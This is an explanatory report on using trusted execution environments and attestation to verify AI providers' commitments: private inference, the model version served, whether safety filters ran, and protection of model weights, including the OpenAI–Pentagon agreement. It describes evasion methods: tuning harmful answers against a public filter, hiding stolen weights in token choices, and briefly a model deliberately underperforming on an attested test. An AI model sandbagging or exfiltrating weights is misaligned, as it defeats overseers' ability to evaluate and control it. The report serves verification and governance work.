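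Tools are harder to fix than hardware because they send data outside the TEE on purpose. When a user of Meta's service asks about the news, a model inside the TEE writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. It does not attach the user's identity, shows users what it searched for and lets them turn searching off. Five hundred characters can still hold a rare diagnosis, a patient's age and the name of a small town. An assistant that also reads email, books appointments and writes to databases would send far more, and every system it uses would need its own assurance. The hospital's summarising service needs none of these tools, so it is one of the easier cases.

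### Misuse that nobody can see

A provider that cannot read requests also cannot see who is abusing its model. In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, which runs its chatbot in Private Processing. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Incognito Chat is the first major AI product with no log of conversations on any server. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise such a system when the company says it cannot see what users asked.

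One partial solution is to run the filter inside the TEE. Good Morning America quotes Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, as saying that the chatbot steers people towards helpful information, then refuses, and eventually stops responding. At launch it accepted and produced only text, which avoided the risks that come with images. For WhatsApp's summaries, a second model checks whether each answer meets Meta's standards. Google also filters answers in a separate TEE. Meta hides the size of the traffic to its classifiers because an observer could otherwise use it to guess their results.

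These filters can block a dangerous answer but cannot report it, so the provider does not learn that a new way of getting round them is spreading and cannot close the account of someone who tries a hundred variations. It also cannot compare one person's requests over time, because stateless servers do not retain requests and anonymous credentials prevent anyone from linking them. These same features protect honest users from being singled out. Meta can still limit how many credentials it issues, which slows an abuser down without identifying them.

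In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a middle course, a system that sends the company only a narrow warning. Combined with a TEE and a public log, this design could let outsiders confirm that only the warning gets out. They would also need to know what triggers it. If the provider keeps its classifier private, as Meta does with its models, outsiders could see from the log that the classifier had changed, but not whether it had begun to flag political speech as well as weapons. A government that could not order the provider to hand over conversations might then order it to change the trigger.

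Keeping no logs can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Someone who got dangerous advice from a chatbot may need a record to prove it, and when the service keeps none, only the user could have saved one. Meta's exportable reports provide such a record for WhatsApp's summaries and writing suggestions, but they are off by default.

Business customers pose less of a problem, because the provider knows who they are. A hospital can identify the doctors who use the service, keep records of their requests under its own key and promise to act on abuse. Microsoft already lets approved customers switch off the data storage it uses for abuse monitoring. The hospital gets stronger privacy by accepting these duties in its contract, but the provider cannot check whether the hospital fulfils them.

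## Proving commitments about the model: its weights, its version and its operators

The hospital's provider promised to write every summary with the model version the hospital had tested. A government that tests a model before release relies on the same promise, because its findings apply only if the developer then serves that model. Developers may also promise governments, evaluators and the public that a model's safeguards are switched on, that its weights stay in named facilities, and that only approved staff operate it. The hospital owned the confidential patient letters that its provider made promises about, but when the promise is about the model, the developer owns the confidential information, makes the promise and controls most of the evidence for it.

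### Matching the served model to the tested one

A model is a set of files, so anyone who has them can compute their hashes and compare these with the hashes of another copy. An attestation report does not automatically cover the weights, because a server may download them after the hardware has measured the software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment that closes this gap.

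1. The builder writes the expected hashes of the model's files into the software image from which the server starts.
2. The attestation covers that image, and with it the expected hashes.
3. The software checks the GPU's own attestation and whether the machine is in full confidential mode.
4. A loader hashes the downloaded weights and settings, and starts the model only if they match.

An evaluator who recorded the hashes during testing can compare them with the approved image without seeing the weights. If the developer alters a single weight, the loader rejects the file. If the developer also alters the expected hash, the measurement changes.

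A model's hash changes whether its developer compresses it to serve it more cheaply or repairs a dangerous fault, so the evaluator must either test the new model or find out how it was derived from the old one. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records how a model was derived. It runs operations such as compression or further training on an Intel TDX machine with an H100, and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. Because training programs read their data in random order, often from disks outside the protected memory, the system hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order. Common operations add less than 11% overhead. The guarantee does not cover physical attacks, including swapping the GPU. The signed record also does not show that the new model is as safe as the original, which only another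 test can establish.

An evaluator can also check the version by rerunning the model. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer's random choices are determined by a starting number, the seed. A second machine with the same seed and weights should therefore produce almost the same text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that one such method recognised a heavily compressed copy almost without error within 300 tokens. This needs no attestation from the developer's servers, but somebody the evaluator trusts must hold the weights. Cryptographic proofs would need neither, but according to Rinberg and colleagues they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

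Few customers can ask for any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found in September that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested inference through their interfaces, although both companies sell confidential machines. Microsoft's confidential inference service is an exception.

### Running the safety test inside the hardware

A matching hash is useful only if the evaluator knows which model took the test. The developer may not want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator may not want to reveal its questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both secrets into a TEE that neither side controls alone. (The project is separate from the similarly named 2026 scheme for secret source code.)

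1. Each side checks the TEE's attestation report. The developer then sends encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted test software and questions.
2. The TEE runs the test in a closed-off compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the result.
3. It signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
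4. When the service goes live, another TEE fetches that statement, hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the two differ. Each answer carries a report linking it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The researchers ran three common benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves have no GPU, so the model ran on ordinary processors, and it had to be compressed to fit in memory.

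| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers, general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, same number of cores, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Fuller-precision model on a GPU, unprotected | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for the unprotected processor. At their prices, the protected test costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and others have measured far smaller slowdowns on such GPUs. A safety test is also a limited job, unlike serving millions of users, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

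The gap in accuracy is more worrying. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed record proving that the compressed model came from the full one. But the two models scored 7.5 points apart on the same test, so a regulator should insist that the tested and served models have the same hash.

As with anything that runs in Nitro Enclaves, users also have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware so that users can choose which maker to trust, but each additional TEE is another place from which the weights and questions could leak. An attested score can still misrepresent a model's abilities if the test is poor or, as the researchers acknowledge, if the model deliberately underperforms.

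### Proving that a safeguard ran

Many of a model's safeguards are separate programs around it, such as filters that check requests and answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a particular filter ran without revealing the rest of the system. A public program containing the filter starts in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent, a model that can use tools, then loads and can reach the user only through that program. Each answer comes with a signed report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer.

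Jin and colleagues tried altering the filter's code, the report and the answer, and the check detected all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE made answering and filtering 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent an hour for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent.

Their safety filter, however, did not run in the TEE. The protected program sent the text through OpenRouter to Llama Guard, Meta's filter model. The report therefore proves that the program requested a check, but the user has to trust the outside services to have run the right model. The filter also detected only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because its code must be public, a dishonest developer can keep testing against it until harmful answers pass. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise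 their system as proof of safety.

A developer could keep a filter secret by having an evaluator test it once in a TEE and publishing only its hash. The developer would then have to repeat the test after every change to the filter, and developers change filters often to counter new ways around them. A valid report also covers only the request it came with, so the developer could still run a second service without the filter for a favoured customer or its own staff.

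The promise about approved staff is even harder to prove. Attested software can refuse remote logins, or require two authorised people to sign any change to the system. But the software checks only their signing keys, which a person can lend or use under pressure, and the developer usually decides who gets a key. Assurance therefore depends mostly on background checks, separation of duties and protection for employees who report violations.

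### Weights that may already have left

The hospital did not need to find every copy of its letters, because it encrypted them before anyone else received them. A developer, by contrast, creates the weights on machines it owns or rents, saves intermediate versions during training, and may have made copies before anyone seals the final model in attested hardware. The seal protects one copy and does not show whether others exist. To rule out earlier copies, the developer would have to train the model inside attested machines from the start, under a key it could not use alone, and a regulator who gets involved only after training is too late to require this.

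The problem is worse when a developer owns the data centre, because it can fit an interposer to its own server without deceiving any guard. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that attested inference does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A company that makes the model, designs the chips and runs the cloud comes close to having that control.

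Keeping weights from a thief is easier, because the developer wants the measure to work. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a server and hides the weights in ordinary answers. At many points a model could plausibly choose any of several words, and the attacker encodes a few bits in the choice. As a defence, a separate, better protected server repeats the calculation as described above and flags words the model should not have chosen. Small differences in arithmetic between machines still let the attacker hide some data, but for a 30-billion-parameter model this is under 0.5% of what was possible without the defence. If a server sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

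That delay shrinks as traffic grows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same rate, about 0.1 bits per token, to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. The hidden channel would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer. Even with a replay check, the rate at which an attacker could steal the model rises in proportion to how much text the developer lets out.

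### Checking a data centre without seeing its secrets

Cankaya and colleagues also propose a way for an outsider to check what leaves a data centre whose owner is under suspicion. They designed it for future international agreements.

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through one gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry hidden signals, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
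3. A processor hashes the contents, and only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, gives the owner a copy of that signal, so the owner can see that nothing else leaves.
4. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must supply the data behind them to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether it matches what the owner declared.

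If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks succeed about 96% of the time, however much traffic the data centre handles.

The design needs no processor that both sides trust, so it avoids attestation's dependence on Intel or NVIDIA. It relies instead on physical security. Inspectors must make sure that data can leave only through the gateway, and not by radio, power line or a disk carried out by hand. The owner must keep all the data behind the hashes. The owner could still leak the result of secret work if it fits into a few bits, by faking hardware failures to signal about a thousand bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, and their software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, a small fraction of a data centre's traffic.

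The secure facility is itself hard to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar one for training, in which a data centre that both sides trust reruns a small part of the declared training and reports only whether this produces the expected weights. Both sides must be confident that the model will not leak. Existing chips are probably not secure enough for that, so the proposal also limits what information can leave the facility and uses staff with little outside contact. The paper estimates that this will be feasible in one to six years.

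These methods do not find undeclared data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding them as a separate task and describe six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially, while the human ones could start with relatively little preparation.

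Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Weights fit on a few disks, which are much easier to hide than that many chips. But serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips, so accounting for chips could limit what someone does with a secret copy, though it would never reveal the copy. That could satisfy a government worried about mass deployment, but not one worried about a single team using the model to design a weapon.

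### A cloud-only promise to the Pentagon

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass surveillance within the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI relies on the system's architecture as well as the contract to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, never on computers in the field ("edge" devices), such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI runs and updates its own filters around the models, and its security-cleared employees take part.

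If the system works that way, its architecture helps enforce the contract, because the military never holds the weights on equipment that works without OpenAI, and the company can change a filter or withdraw the service. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that cloud systems are easier to cut off but can still run automated decision-making. This weakens OpenAI's argument that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, at least for weapons that stay connected.

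The cloud limit is less well documented than the limits on use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement restricts the models to "cloud networks". However, the clauses OpenAI published cover only what the department may do with the system, and the cloud limit appears in the company's own description. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract papers later released through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They include an amendment of 27 February that lets OpenAI's engineers work inside military commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", so the public cannot tell whether the cloud limit is a binding term or a design choice that the parties could change.

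OpenAI says the architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, meaning independently of the department. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account, and the company does not mention attestation. It could have released the decryption key for the weights only to attested machines in agreed data centres, so that a copy taken to the field would be unusable.

The customer has also pushed against the safeguards. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar, notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the published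 terms don't settle whether the filter or the contract prevails if OpenAI's filter blocks a use that the contract permits as lawful. A January memo from the defence secretary had told the department to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military uses.

### The European test applied to AI commitments

The test in *Schrems II* and the EDPB's recommendations is whether a measure still works against the party with both a reason and the power to defeat it. This test applies closely to the Pentagon agreement. Tillipman argues that such contracts bind only those who sign them, and that remedies generally arrive months or years after the disputed use. The department signed, unlike the surveillance agencies in *Schrems II*, but the contract defines its limits largely by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI could terminate the agreement, but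 Tillipman cites a report that officials would use government powers to keep Anthropic's model if that company tried to withdraw it from military use.

A cloud limit is stronger than a contract clause because it takes effect before the disputed use. It still depends on a company that the same government can pressure or order, and it leaves the weights on machines within that government's reach. By the EDPB's standard, it would support the promise but not guarantee it.

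The test also works well for deciding who should hold the keys and check the evidence. A verifier run by the developer gives a regulator little protection from the developer, just as the operator's own verifier gave the hospital little protection from the operator. The regulator should therefore keep the list of accepted hashes and check the reports itself. A developer that rents machines from an unrelated cloud company can offer stronger evidence than one that owns its data centres, because the cloud company can act as a witness, although an outside operator was the main worry in the case of customers' data.

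The analogy does not hold for secrecy, because the developer already has the weights it trained and encrypting them later cannot change that. In *Schrems II*, the adversary was a state seeking data it did not yet have, so encryption with the key held in Europe could keep the data from it.

The comparison also fails because legal duties constrain a dishonest developer more than they did a foreign intelligence service. Standard clauses could not bind the American agencies, but a country's law can bind a developer within its jurisdiction. A regulator can demand records, question employees under threat of penalty, protect whistleblowers and fine a company that swaps its model. Rival states cannot fine each other's laboratories, so proposals for international agreements depend heavily on inspection and hardware.

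The required strength of proof also differs. Disclosure of a patient letter can't be undone, so the EDPB looked for measures that prevent access altogether. If a developer serves the wrong model for a week, an evaluator can discover it afterwards and the developer can restore the right one, so random checks that usually catch cheating may deter it enough. Weight theft is more like the disclosure of the letter, because the thief can keep using and copying the weights.
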